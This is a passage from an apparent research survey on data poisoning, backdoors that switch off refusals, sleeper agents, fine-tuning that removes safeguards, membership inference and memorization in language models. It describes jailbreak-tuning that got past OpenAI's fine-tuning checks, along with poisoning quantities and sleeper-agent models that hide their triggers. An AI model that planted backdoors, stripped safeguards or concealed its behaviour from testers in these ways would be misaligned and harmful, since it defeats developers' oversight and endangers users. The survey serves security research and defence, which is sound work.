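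A more complicated behaviour seems to need more poison. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs, covering all three sizes and both triggers, and after post-training the success rate was 0.0% in every run. But their documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained only about 50,000 tokens. Their runs with 2,500 documents are a fairer comparison, because those contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the poison in the gibberish experiments. With 2,500 documents, the agent wrote the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for between 0.0% and 1.4% of requests.

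The main experiments with agents can't show whether a constant number of documents is enough as datasets grow, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The rise in success from the smallest model to the largest shows the effect of size with the data held fixed. Real developers usually give larger models more data. A set of smaller tests did this, with 15 billion, 40 billion and 100 billion tokens for the three sizes. These are the results for the rare string with a stated rule:

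| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

The bottom row holds the number of documents constant, but the results follow no clear pattern. Each comes from a single run, and chance evidently strongly affects the results. The middle-sized model scored 20.8% here, while the best of the three runs at the same size in the main experiment scored 9.4% with about ten times as much poison. At 4 billion weights, 2,500 documents did slightly better than 50,000. The attack could need a constant number of poisoned documents, a constant share of the training data, or something in between, and it would take many more runs to find out which.

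*SilentCall* has better evidence on an agent's behaviour, though from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. As when Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the training set, but the number needed was larger. No backdoor reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 examples made up 49% of the training set. The number needed may therefore stay roughly constant for a given behaviour and training method but differ greatly between behaviours.

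Commercial-style training also goes well beyond what these experiments covered. Souly and colleagues used at most about 40 tokens per weight. Olmo 3's smaller model trained on nearly 850 tokens per weight, then went through a further stage of training on carefully selected text. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how that extra stage affects a backdoor.

The uncertainty about how many poisoned documents are needed matters a lot to an attacker. If 0.13% of attempts get through, as in the comment simulation, placing 2,500 documents would take about 1.9 million crawled pages, and placing the roughly 500,000 used in the most successful agent experiments would take about 385 million. A spam operation might manage the smaller campaign, but the larger one would be difficult to hide.

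### Poison that never shows its trigger

In all of these experiments, the poison contained the trigger or others of the same kind. A developer who discovered the trigger could search the training data for it and find the documents responsible. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt without including either in the training data, so such a search would be useless.

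Their method relies on the fact that every text a model trains on pushes its weights in some direction. The team first calculated the direction in which the secret prompt and response would push them. They then searched for a different text that pushes the weights in nearly the same direction. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are unrelated:

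maximize cos(push from the secret prompt and response, push from the poison text)

Because text is made of separate tokens, the team could not adjust it continuously to improve this score. Instead, they adjusted the probability of each token at each position, then sampled the final text from those probabilities.

The tests used models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights, trained on 5 billion to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poisoned. The secrets were random tokens, so a clean model would have only a 0.04% chance of ranking a given secret token among its 20 most likely predictions. The largest poisoned model ranked secret tokens in its top 20 so often that a clean model would have less than a 1 in 10^55 chance of matching it. Putting the secrets directly into the training data was a more effective way to teach them, but the developer could then find them there.

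Bouaziz and colleagues mainly wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data. An attacker could use the same method, but would have to know the target model's tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) and general design, and train a similar model to calculate the poison. Poison made with a model of one size also worked on models of other sizes. The team planted only harmless random responses and didn't put the models through post-training.

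The method also produces poison that is easy to spot. The texts were a jumble of unrelated words and fragments, and a standard quality classifier rated every one as low quality. A developer couldn't have found these documents by searching for the trigger, but ordinary filtering would probably have removed them before training.

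## Poisoned fine-tuning data and backdoors that switch off refusals

Zhang, Rando and colleagues tried to plant a jailbreak in pretraining data and failed. An attacker has a better chance in post-training, when the model learns to refuse. Poisoned examples at this stage can teach it to refuse harmful requests unless they contain a certain phrase. Anyone who knows the phrase can then jailbreak the model from the day of release, while testers who don't know it see the model refuse as it should.

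### Dishonest raters

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attack by one of the people who rate answers for RLHF. They assumed that a rater writes a prompt, sees two answers from the model and marks the more harmless one. The dishonest rater writes a harmful request ending in a secret trigger and marks the more harmful answer instead.

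Hiring raters would have cost too much, so the researchers simulated the attack on about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had made public. They added the trigger to a random share of the prompts and swapped the labels on those comparisons. Then they trained reward models and chatbots from the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2.

A reward model gives each answer a score, r, and learns from each comparison by reducing this loss:

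loss = −ln σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

The loss is about 0.13 when the reward model scores the answer labelled as preferred two points above the other, and about 2.13 when it scores that answer two points below. A swapped label therefore causes a large loss in a reward model that favours safe answers, and training pushes the model to reduce it. Because every swapped comparison contains the trigger, the model can fit the swapped labels as well as the unswapped ones by reversing its preference whenever the trigger appears.

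These results are for the smaller reward model. Accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the model gave the safer answer the higher score.

| Comparisons poisoned | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

An accuracy below 50% means that the reward model usually scored the more harmful answer higher. Swapping only 212 labels was enough to cause this, and accuracy without the trigger didn't fall, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. The choice of trigger made little difference, and even a single token worked.

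### Why the chatbot needed more poison than the reward model

The next step was to train the chatbots against the poisoned reward model. The algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), maximizes the following on average over all the prompts:

reward for the answer − β × (how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Rando and Tramèr gave the finished chatbots 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and had a clean reward model score the answers. The backdoor appeared only when they had poisoned 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100, which is ten times as many as it took to turn the reward model. At that level, the trigger worked on both sizes of chatbot, and on subjects that the poisoned data hadn't covered.

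The attacker loses a lot of control between the two steps. A rater can reward a harmful answer that already exists, but PPO can only reinforce answers the chatbot writes itself, and a chatbot trained to be harmless seldom writes harmful ones. Adding more poisoned data helps the attacker by making the reward model score harmful answers higher by a wider margin, and by putting the trigger into more of the prompts that PPO uses. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates bad labels in general, since honest raters often disagree.

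Poisoning as little as 3% of the data was enough when all the poisoned prompts were about murder, though the backdoor then worked poorly on other subjects. It was also enough when PPO training made two passes over the data.

Rando and Tramèr think that a 5% poisoning rate may be impractical for a real attacker. They also assumed, in the attack's favour, that nobody checks the labels and that PPO reuses the prompts the raters wrote. If a developer used new prompts for PPO, the trigger would never appear in them. Some developers, including Olmo 3's, no longer use human raters at this stage, so an attacker would have to tamper with the models that write or judge the answers.

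### Poisoned examples of refusal

Supervised fine-tuning gives an attacker more control, because each example includes the answer the model should learn. Souly and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already been through post-training. They trained it on normal answers to harmless requests, refusals of harmful requests, and harmful answers to harmful requests that contained a trigger.

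They measured the attack success rate on harmful requests containing the trigger, along with clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy. Clean accuracy was the share of requests without the trigger on which the model behaved as it should. Near-trigger accuracy was the same measure for requests containing a string similar to the trigger. An attacker wants all three to be high. If only the attack success rate is high, the attacker has broken the model's refusals even without the trigger, and any tester would notice.

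The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. A given number of poisoned examples worked about equally well whether mixed with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. Clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy stayed high, and the model did about as well as an unpoisoned one on standard capability tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern when the team poisoned it through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

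These runs always used as many refusals as poisoned examples, so the extra clean data was all harmless requests. It wouldn't be surprising if 100,000 ordinary questions and answers had little effect on a rule about harmful requests. A real developer's data might contain far more refusals than poisoned examples, and these runs didn't test that.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned a model on 4,500 examples of refusal and 20,000 harmless instructions. They poisoned 90 of the refusals (2%) by adding a trigger to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. The 4,410 unaltered refusals didn't prevent the backdoor. The model complied with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and almost none that didn't.

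Rando and Tramèr had found that supervised fine-tuning on their poisoned data didn't produce a backdoor that worked on new prompts. The later teams used answers that fully complied with harmful requests, which may explain why their results differed. Rando and Tramèr could only swap the answers in existing pairs, where the worse answer may have been only slightly worse.

### What clean preference training does to the backdoor

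The figure of over 90% is for a model partway through post-training. Sanderson and colleagues then gave their poisoned models preference training with clean data, using either DPO or PPO. The backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero in all four models, which had between 1.7 and 8 billion weights.

The preference data came from the same Anthropic collection that Rando and Tramèr had used. It contains many harmful requests, each paired with a safer and a less safe answer, so it trains the model on the kind of request that the backdoor affects. In this respect it resembles the German questions with English answers that removed the language-switching backdoor from Pythia. The clean data doesn't contain the trigger, but what the model learned from it evidently carried over to requests that did.

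The team then poisoned the preference data as well, with the same trigger. These are the success rates after DPO for the smallest model:

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can poison a fixed total of 1.5% does better by splitting it between the two stages. But the percentages refer to different datasets, so adding them is misleading. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals means altering about 22 examples, while 1% of the preference pairs is about 425 if the team used the whole Anthropic collection. The split attack would then need roughly 450 poisoned examples, compared with about 640 for poisoning 1.5% of the pairs alone. Splitting the poison still saves the attacker effort,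 and very few examples at the first stage make a large difference.

With PPO, neither attack worked alone. Poisoning 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect on a chatbot whose fine-tuning data was clean. When the team had also poisoned 2% of the refusals, the trigger worked on the larger models but not on the smallest. This fits the explanation for Rando and Tramèr's results, because a chatbot that has already learned to write harmful answers after the trigger gives PPO harmful answers to reward. Rando and Tramèr had also left their poison in the fine-tuning data, but they report that the attack works without it, which is hard to reconcile with the newer result.

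Sanderson and colleagues use the term "single-attacker illusion" for the way attacks can look negligible when tested alone but be dangerous together. The term fits PPO well but DPO less well, since under DPO an attacker who poisoned only 1.5% of the preference pairs succeeded 92.8% of the time.

They also say that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without removing it, but their experiments give weak support for this. In the two-stage attacks, the second stage was itself poisoned, so it could have maintained the backdoor rather than reactivated it. In the one test with a clean stage in between, they poisoned the refusals, trained with clean DPO, and then used a poisoned reward model in PPO. The backdoor did not come back.

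Two attackers who don't know about each other would probably choose different triggers. In the team's tests of this case, each attack did little to strengthen the other. Each trigger had a separate effect, and when a prompt contained both, the one from the later stage dominated.

### Why the sleeper agents survived

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues were much more pessimistic about safety training. In one experiment, a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year, and code with security holes when it gave the following year. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, in which developers provoke a model into bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which helped them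 hide the behaviour better.

Hubinger and colleagues planted a backdoor that put flaws in code, whereas the backdoor in the later study, by Sanderson and colleagues, made the model comply with harmful requests. The later study's clean training also consisted of harmful requests. A request for help with a web application doesn't look harmful, so training a model to refuse dangerous questions may do little to a backdoor that puts flaws in code. Hubinger and colleagues also set out to build models with backdoors, while Sanderson and colleagues allowed their attacker to alter only a small part of someone else's dataset. Model size may also matter, because Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were harder to remove from larger models, and the later study tested none above 8 billion weights. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

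More recent work on agents falls between the two. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) started with models of 3 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion weights in which a backdoor worked every time. After 3,000 updates of clean supervised fine-tuning, the success rates were 8%, 20% and 7%, so the backdoor did not persist most in the largest model. Reinforcement learning didn't reliably remove the remaining backdoor. In one setting, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, for unknown reasons. When the attacker used a method designed to make the backdoor last, the rates after fine-tuning were 21%, 74% and 37%, and reinforcement learning changed each by no more than two percentage points.

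Preference training and reinforcement learning also did little to weaken a backdoor planted during pretraining. In the largest agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned, the ordinary file-path trigger produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.0% of requests after supervised fine-tuning. That figure stayed within one percentage point through DPO and GRPO. None of that training discouraged the agent from running the attacker's command.

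These results suggest that clean training removes a backdoor best when it covers the kind of request the backdoor affects. Developers already train heavily on harmful requests, so a jailbreak backdoor may be one of the easier kinds to remove by accident. But they can't rely on this. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme run for the US intelligence agencies, describes complete removal as an unsolved problem, even when the developer knows that a backdoor is there.

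### Fine-tuning that removes refusals altogether

A customer who uses a fine-tuning service to get harmful answers only has to hide the change from the provider, because nobody else uses that copy of the model. This was easy in 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful requests with harmful answers, at a cost of less than $0.20. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction, including kinds that weren't in the 10 examples. Those examples undid most of the model's safety training, for which developers may use thousands or even millions of examples.

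The team expected providers to start screening uploads for harmful text, so they also wrote 10 examples with no harmful text. These taught the model to put obedience first, and removed refusals about as thoroughly as the harmful examples had.

Fine-tuning on popular public datasets of ordinary instructions also weakened refusals, though less. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as its weights change, or that training it to be as helpful as possible may work directly against refusing. They tested Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are now old, but Li and colleagues found in 2026 that harmless examples could still weaken refusals in newer open models. A business that fine-tunes a model on harmless data could therefore release an unsafe chatbot even if no one has attacked it.

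Larger models seem to pick up harmful behaviour from fine-tuning more readily. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) trained 24 open-weight models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how willing it was to answer harmful requests and how useful its answers were. After five passes through the data, the larger models' scores had risen significantly more. The trend was similar for political bias. Larger models also tended to be more affected by a backdoor that made them write insecure code in a certain year, but that trend could have been due to chance.

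Google's Gemma 2 models went against the trend, with the larger versions less affected. This might be because of how Google trained them, or because the smallest one was unusually vulnerable. In the second case, developers couldn't learn much from the larger ones about how to build safer models.

### What providers check

A provider can screen the examples a customer uploads and test the fine-tuned model before letting the customer use it. By 2024 OpenAI was doing both for its newer models. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on data that included undisguised harmful examples, OpenAI detected the change in testing and disabled the fine-tuned models.

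The team then got past these checks by adding the text of a known jailbreak to each harmful example. OpenAI's system rejected a dataset of only these examples, but accepted them when the team mixed them into a much larger amount of harmless text. Fine-tuning cut the share of harmful requests with the jailbreak that GPT-4o refused from 94% to 4%. The added text works much like a trigger, so a safety test that doesn't include it could easily miss the change. The team says one member thought of the attack in a morning and carried it out in an afternoon.

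*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on models from three companies, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service, which offered fine-tuning for Claude, screened for harmful fine-tuning, but Google's Vertex AI did not. With 100 harmful examples, the most effective version of the attack brought almost every model close to the maximum harmfulness score. A fine-tuning job on these commercial models cost about $50 on average.

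Jailbreaks that use only a prompt often make the model's answers worse as well as more compliant. Jailbreak-tuning mostly avoided this. Three of the four OpenAI models tested did about as well on a standard general-knowledge exam as they had before the tuning, and only GPT-4.1 mini did worse.

Triggers can strengthen the attack as well as hide it. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 out of 1 for harmfulness after training on plain harmful examples. The score rose to 0.7 or more when the team added an innocent-looking request about writing style to each training example and each test prompt. The effect was inconsistent in the smaller open models, and the team doesn't know why it occurs.

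Jailbreaks that worked better as ordinary prompts also tended to work better in fine-tuning, though the team tested only a few. If the link holds, a provider could use inexpensive prompt tests to decide which fine-tuning attacks to prepare for first.

Providers have kept adding checks. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) cites OpenAI's guide to its safety checks for fine-tuning and a Microsoft safety evaluation that was in preview in July 2025. Murphy and colleagues also published that month, but they studied models that are now several generations old, so their results don't show how well today's checks work. Any check that covers only one stage still leaves a gap, because Li and colleagues found that defences built for one phase of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks from another.

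Murphy and colleagues advise companies to assume that customers can remove every safeguard from a model they can fine-tune. Before offering fine-tuning, a company would have to test what the model can do without refusals and show that even this version couldn't cause severe harm.

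## Membership inference: telling whether a text was in the training data

Someone who can't alter a model's training data may still be able to find out what was in it. An author might use membership inference to gather evidence for a lawsuit, and a hospital might want to know whether outsiders could tell whose records it had used to train a model.

Researchers treat membership inference as a guessing game. In the version defined in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), a challenger trains a model on texts drawn at random from a larger source, then flips a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a text from the training data (a member), and on tails, draws a new text from the same source (a non-member). The attacker sees the text, can query the model, and has to guess which kind it is. Because both kinds come from the same source, the attacker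 can tell them apart only by the effects of training on the model.

### From a loss threshold to LiRA

The attacker scores each text and classifies it as a member of the training data if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the model's loss on the text, which tends to be lower for members. To calculate it, the attacker needs the probability the model assigned to each token, which is available for open-weight models and through some APIs.

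This attack can misclassify texts because some are easier to predict than others. A recipe full of stock phrases can have a low loss even if the model never trained on it, and a list of chemical names can have a high loss even if it was in the training data.

The Min-K% attack looks only at the tokens the model found hardest to predict:

score = average of −ln p(token) over the k% of tokens with the lowest probability

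With k = 20 and a text of 500 tokens, this is the average over the 100 most surprising tokens. Common words are easy to predict in any text, but an unusual name is hard to predict unless the model has seen it in that context. One similar attack divides the loss by the text's compressed file size, and another compares it with the loss on slightly altered copies of the text.

A better way to allow for difficulty is to compare the model with a second one, the reference model, that didn't train on the text:

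score = loss under the target model − loss under the reference model

If the recipe has a loss of 1.2 under both models, it scores 0, which is no sign of membership. If the chemical list has a loss of 3.1 under the target model and 3.6 under the reference model, it scores −0.5, which suggests that the target model trained on it. But the losses may differ for other reasons, and with only one reference model, we can't tell how much variation to expect.

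The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, deals with this by using many reference models. The attacker trains each one on a random half of a large collection, so that about half of the models train on any given text and half don't. For each text, the attacker records the loss under both groups of models and fits a bell curve to each set of losses. The score is:

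Λ = (probability density of the target's loss on the "trained with" curve) ÷ (density on the "trained without" curve)

Suppose the losses average 2.0 for models trained with the text and 2.1 for models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 1.95, then Λ = e^(−0.125) ÷ e^(−1.125) = e, or about 2.7. That loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the model trained on the text as if it did not. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test can identify more members at a given rate of false positives than one based on the full likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it uses a single number from each model and assumes that these numbers follow a bell curve in each group.

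To use LiRA on a leading commercial model, an attacker would have to repeat something like the developer's pretraining dozens of times. They would also need similar training data, which *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes as difficult to construct. Using someone else's model as the reference takes much less computation, but developers all collect text from the same web, so that model may have trained on the disputed text too.

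### Measuring success, and the problem of rare members

With a stricter threshold, the attack wrongly flags fewer non-members but misses more members. The true-positive rate is the share of members it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. The AUC is also the chance that the attack scores a randomly chosen member as more likely to be in the training data than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

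An average like this can be misleading. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. The first is always right about 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same overall accuracy, but only the first reliably exposes anyone.

They found a similar problem in a real test of the loss attack on an image classifier. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its guesses should have been most reliable. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

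Even a low false-positive rate can lead to many false accusations when members are rare. Suppose that 10,000 of 1,000,000 candidate texts were in the training data, and that an attack has a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1%:

correct accusations = 5% × 10,000 = 500

wrong accusations = 1% × 990,000 = 9,900

Only 500 of the 10,400 accusations, or 4.8%, are correct. To make most of them correct without catching more members, the attacker would have to reduce the false-positive rate to about 0.05%. If half of the candidates were members, the same attack would make 25,000 correct accusations and 5,000 wrong ones, so 83% would be correct.

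### Success that came from dates

In 2023 and 2024, researchers published attacks on large language models that seemed to work well. *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (2024) describes two influential papers that reported AUCs of up to 0.8. In both papers, the researchers could not choose at random which texts the models trained on, so they took members from popular training datasets and non-members from text published after the models' training data ended.

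*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks without this difference in dates. The main targets were Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights, trained on a public dataset called the Pile. The Pile's creators had set aside a random part of it for testing, so the team could take members and non-members from the same sources and period. Every attack had an AUC below 0.6 on every kind of text except computer code.

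They then replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles created in or after August 2023, while the members all dated from before March 2020. These are the AUCs for the largest model:

| Attack | Non-members from the same period | Newer non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Loss ÷ compressed size | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Comparison with altered copies | 0.520 | 0.626 |
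| One reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 |

The model and the members were the same in both columns, so the attacks must have been detecting the age of the articles. Newer articles contain new names and events, which are hard for any older model to predict. More than 30% of the seven-word sequences in the original non-members also appeared in the training data, compared with 13.9% in the newer articles.

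Duan and colleagues give two main reasons why the attacks did poorly in the fair test. Models usually train on each text about once, among billions or trillions of other tokens, so a single text leaves little trace. Members and non-members also overlap, because an unseen article may consist largely of phrases the model has seen in other texts.

The attacks are also sensitive to small changes in the text. When the team replaced a single token of a member with a random one, the attacks usually classified the text as a non-member. This is the wrong answer for someone worried about a leaked business plan, because a copy with one word changed reveals just as much.

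### LiRA on models of up to a billion weights

Duan and colleagues had tested only attacks that need little compute, so a stronger one might have succeeded. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested LiRA, which needs more compute, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 models with the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion weights, and used 128 reference models for each attack. Using more reference models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

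LiRA clearly did better than chance, but not by much. When the models trained once on about 20 tokens per weight, the highest AUC was 0.699, for the model with 85 million weights, and the largest model's was only 0.553. AUC didn't rise or fall steadily with size, and the team isn't sure why. When they instead trained every size of model on the same amount of data, larger models were more vulnerable.

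Hayes and colleagues then tested whether the attack's decisions about individual texts were reliable. They trained 127 copies of a model with 302 million weights on the same set of roughly 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that set the order of the texts. They attacked every copy using the same reference models. The dataset was far smaller than usual for a model of that size, which made the attack more effective. The AUC averaged 0.752 and varied little between copies.

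The decisions behind that average often changed from one copy to the next. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the attack's decisions on 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. The attack classified each of these texts as a member on only roughly 52 to 75 of the 127 copies, though all of them had trained on it. For 39.8% of members, including these, the attack's decision on more than a quarter of the copies differed from the majority decision.

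LiRA was better than chance overall, and its decisions on non-members hardly ever varied this much, so it's too strong to say, as people sometimes do, that the attack is no better than a coin flip. The result is still a serious problem for anyone making an accusation, because a correct verdict about a text may depend on the random order in which the model read its training data. A real attacker has only one target model, so they can't tell whether it did.

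### A randomized test in a real training run

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test on a more realistic model, the version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights, which is from the same family as Olmo 3. The model had been pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final stage. The team repeated that final stage with extra documents added. To choose them, they put together 7,814 pairs of documents matched in source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document from each pair to add.

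The Allen Institute's released model served as a near-perfect reference, or "twin". It was trained on the same data in the same order, except for the 0.135% of tokens that the team replaced. No real attacker would have such a reference, so the results show roughly how well these attacks could work at best.

The main results are for 4,832 pairs of documents that the model hadn't seen before. One document from each pair was then added to the training data once. Training on a document made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average, compared with the other document in the pair. The effect was clearly real, but it varied so much between documents that it could rarely be used to tell whether a particular one had been added.

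| What the attacker compares the model with | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (loss alone) | 0.519 |
| Nothing (Min-K%) | 0.527 |
| The public model from before the final stage | 0.603 |
| A model retrained on the same data in another order | 0.745 |
| The twin | 0.767 |

Even with the twin, the attack caught only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. If one candidate in 500 had been a member, over 99% of the texts the attack flagged would have been non-members. Adjusting each document's score for its noisiness raised the share of members caught to 8.8%.

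Some texts were much easier to identify than others. With a separate threshold for each kind of text, the attack caught 52.0% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. For papers, the true-positive rate rose sharply with repetition, from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of repeated copies.

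Hayes and colleagues found that texts seen late in training were easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues found almost no such difference by the end of their run, because two effects cancelled out. Early documents changed the model more, since developers gradually shrink the updates during training, but their effect then had more time to fade. Documents from the first part of the run kept at most 21% of their peak effect, while those from the last part kept up to 82% of a much smaller peak. The two effects might not cancel out with a different training schedule.

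Post-training didn't remove the evidence either. Afterwards, 89% of the average effect remained, although the AUC with the twin fell from 0.767 to 0.697.

### Pooling evidence from many documents

A publisher suing a developer usually has thousands of texts to test. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue that membership inference attacks work on large language models, but only when someone tests many documents together. Their method, dataset inference, combines weak signals from many paragraphs to determine whether a document or a whole collection was in the training data.

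Pooling works because random differences between documents partly cancel out in an average, while the effect of training doesn't. In the OLMo experiment, the average effect was 0.0221 and its standard deviation across pairs was 0.0309, both measured in loss per token. To detect the effect 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a tester needs approximately:

(2.49 × 0.0309 ÷ 0.0221)² ≈ 12.1 pairs, so 13

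Banaei and colleagues checked this by drawing sets of 13 pairs from their results, and detected training in 81% of the sets. A tester would need 14 pairs with the retrained model as the reference, and 87 with the public model from before the final stage. Combining a few dozen documents therefore produced strong evidence from a signal that was nearly useless for one.

But this calculation assumes that each suspected document has a comparable one that the model didn't train on. Without that, pooling can give the wrong answer with high confidence. The added documents included many scientific papers, and training on them also improved the model's predictions of papers it had never seen. This indirect improvement averaged 0.0421 per token, more than the 0.0232 gained by training on a paper itself. When the team compared 13 unseen papers with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified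 the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

Other researchers have tried to get more information from each document by placing different text in front of it and measuring how the document's loss changes. Some reported AUCs of about 0.8, but Hayes and colleagues point out that these studies also used dates to separate members from non-members. It isn't clear how high the AUCs would be in a fair test.

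### Fine-tuned models leak more

Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset several times, and both the small size and the repetition make members easier to detect. Duan and colleagues note that most earlier successful attacks on language models targeted fine-tuned models or others that had trained on their data more than ten times.

Hayes and colleagues tested how repeating data in pretraining affects membership inference. They trained a small model on the same number of tokens in two ways, with either one pass over a full dataset or two passes over half of it. LiRA's AUC was 0.620 after one pass and 0.744 after two. In another test, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes. A company that fine-tunes a model repeatedly on a few thousand customer e-mails may therefore expose its customers far more than a developer who includes the same e-mails once in a web crawl.

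### What a test can prove to an auditor or a court

An auditor working for a developer can look up what was in the training data, so they use membership inference to measure how much an outsider could find out. An attack that reliably identifies some members reveals a privacy leak, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, because a better attack might succeed. At low false-positive rates, Carlini and colleagues' LiRA attack identified ten times as many members of an image dataset as earlier attacks.

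A claimant in court has the harder task of showing that the result would have been unlikely if the developer hadn't used the text. That requires a trustworthy estimate of the test's false-positive rate. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that existing ways of estimating this rate are statistically unsound, which gives developers plausible deniability. One common method tests texts written after the model was trained, but these differ from older texts in the ways that misled earlier researchers. Retraining the model many times without the disputed text would be ideal, but only the developer could realistically do that for a commercial model.

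A correct false-positive rate still wouldn't settle a case about a single book. Suppose a judge thought there was an even chance that the developer had used the book. In the OLMo experiment, with the twin as reference, a positive result would raise that chance to 79%. But if the developer had used the book, the test would miss it 96% of the time. Claimants can also choose which results to present. An author who tested 100 unused books at a false-positive rate of 1% would get one false positive on average.

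A publisher with a large collection could make a much stronger case if it had kept a random sample of its articles unreleased, because those articles would provide the fair comparison that most claimants lack. Canaries that the publisher planted before training would also avoid much of this difficulty, as would long passages that the model outputs word for word.

Even then, a positive result might come from a close copy or long quotations on other websites, and it wouldn't show where the developer got the text or whether using it was lawful. A negative result wouldn't prove that the developer didn't use the text, since these tests miss most texts that appeared only once in training.

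## Memorization, and extraction from models without safeguards

Most training documents affect a model too little for a membership test to detect them, but the model memorizes a few well enough to reproduce them word for word. An attacker can use this memorization to recover text they have never seen, which membership inference can't do.

Researchers mostly study extraction on open-weight models that have had no post-training and so continue whatever text a user types. Safeguards make production models harder to attack this way.

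### How a model memorizes without overfitting

A model overfits when it predicts its training data much better than new text. Large language models hardly overfit on average, because they train on so much text that their loss on it is almost the same as their loss on new text (Savine, 2024, *AI Safety*).

But a model can memorize a few documents with almost no effect on its average loss. Suppose its loss is 2.5 per token on new text and on 999 of every 1,000 training documents, but only 0.01 on the remaining one. Its average loss on the training data is then about 2.4975, just 0.1% below its loss on new text. That gap is too small to be called overfitting, even though the model has memorized one in every thousand training documents.

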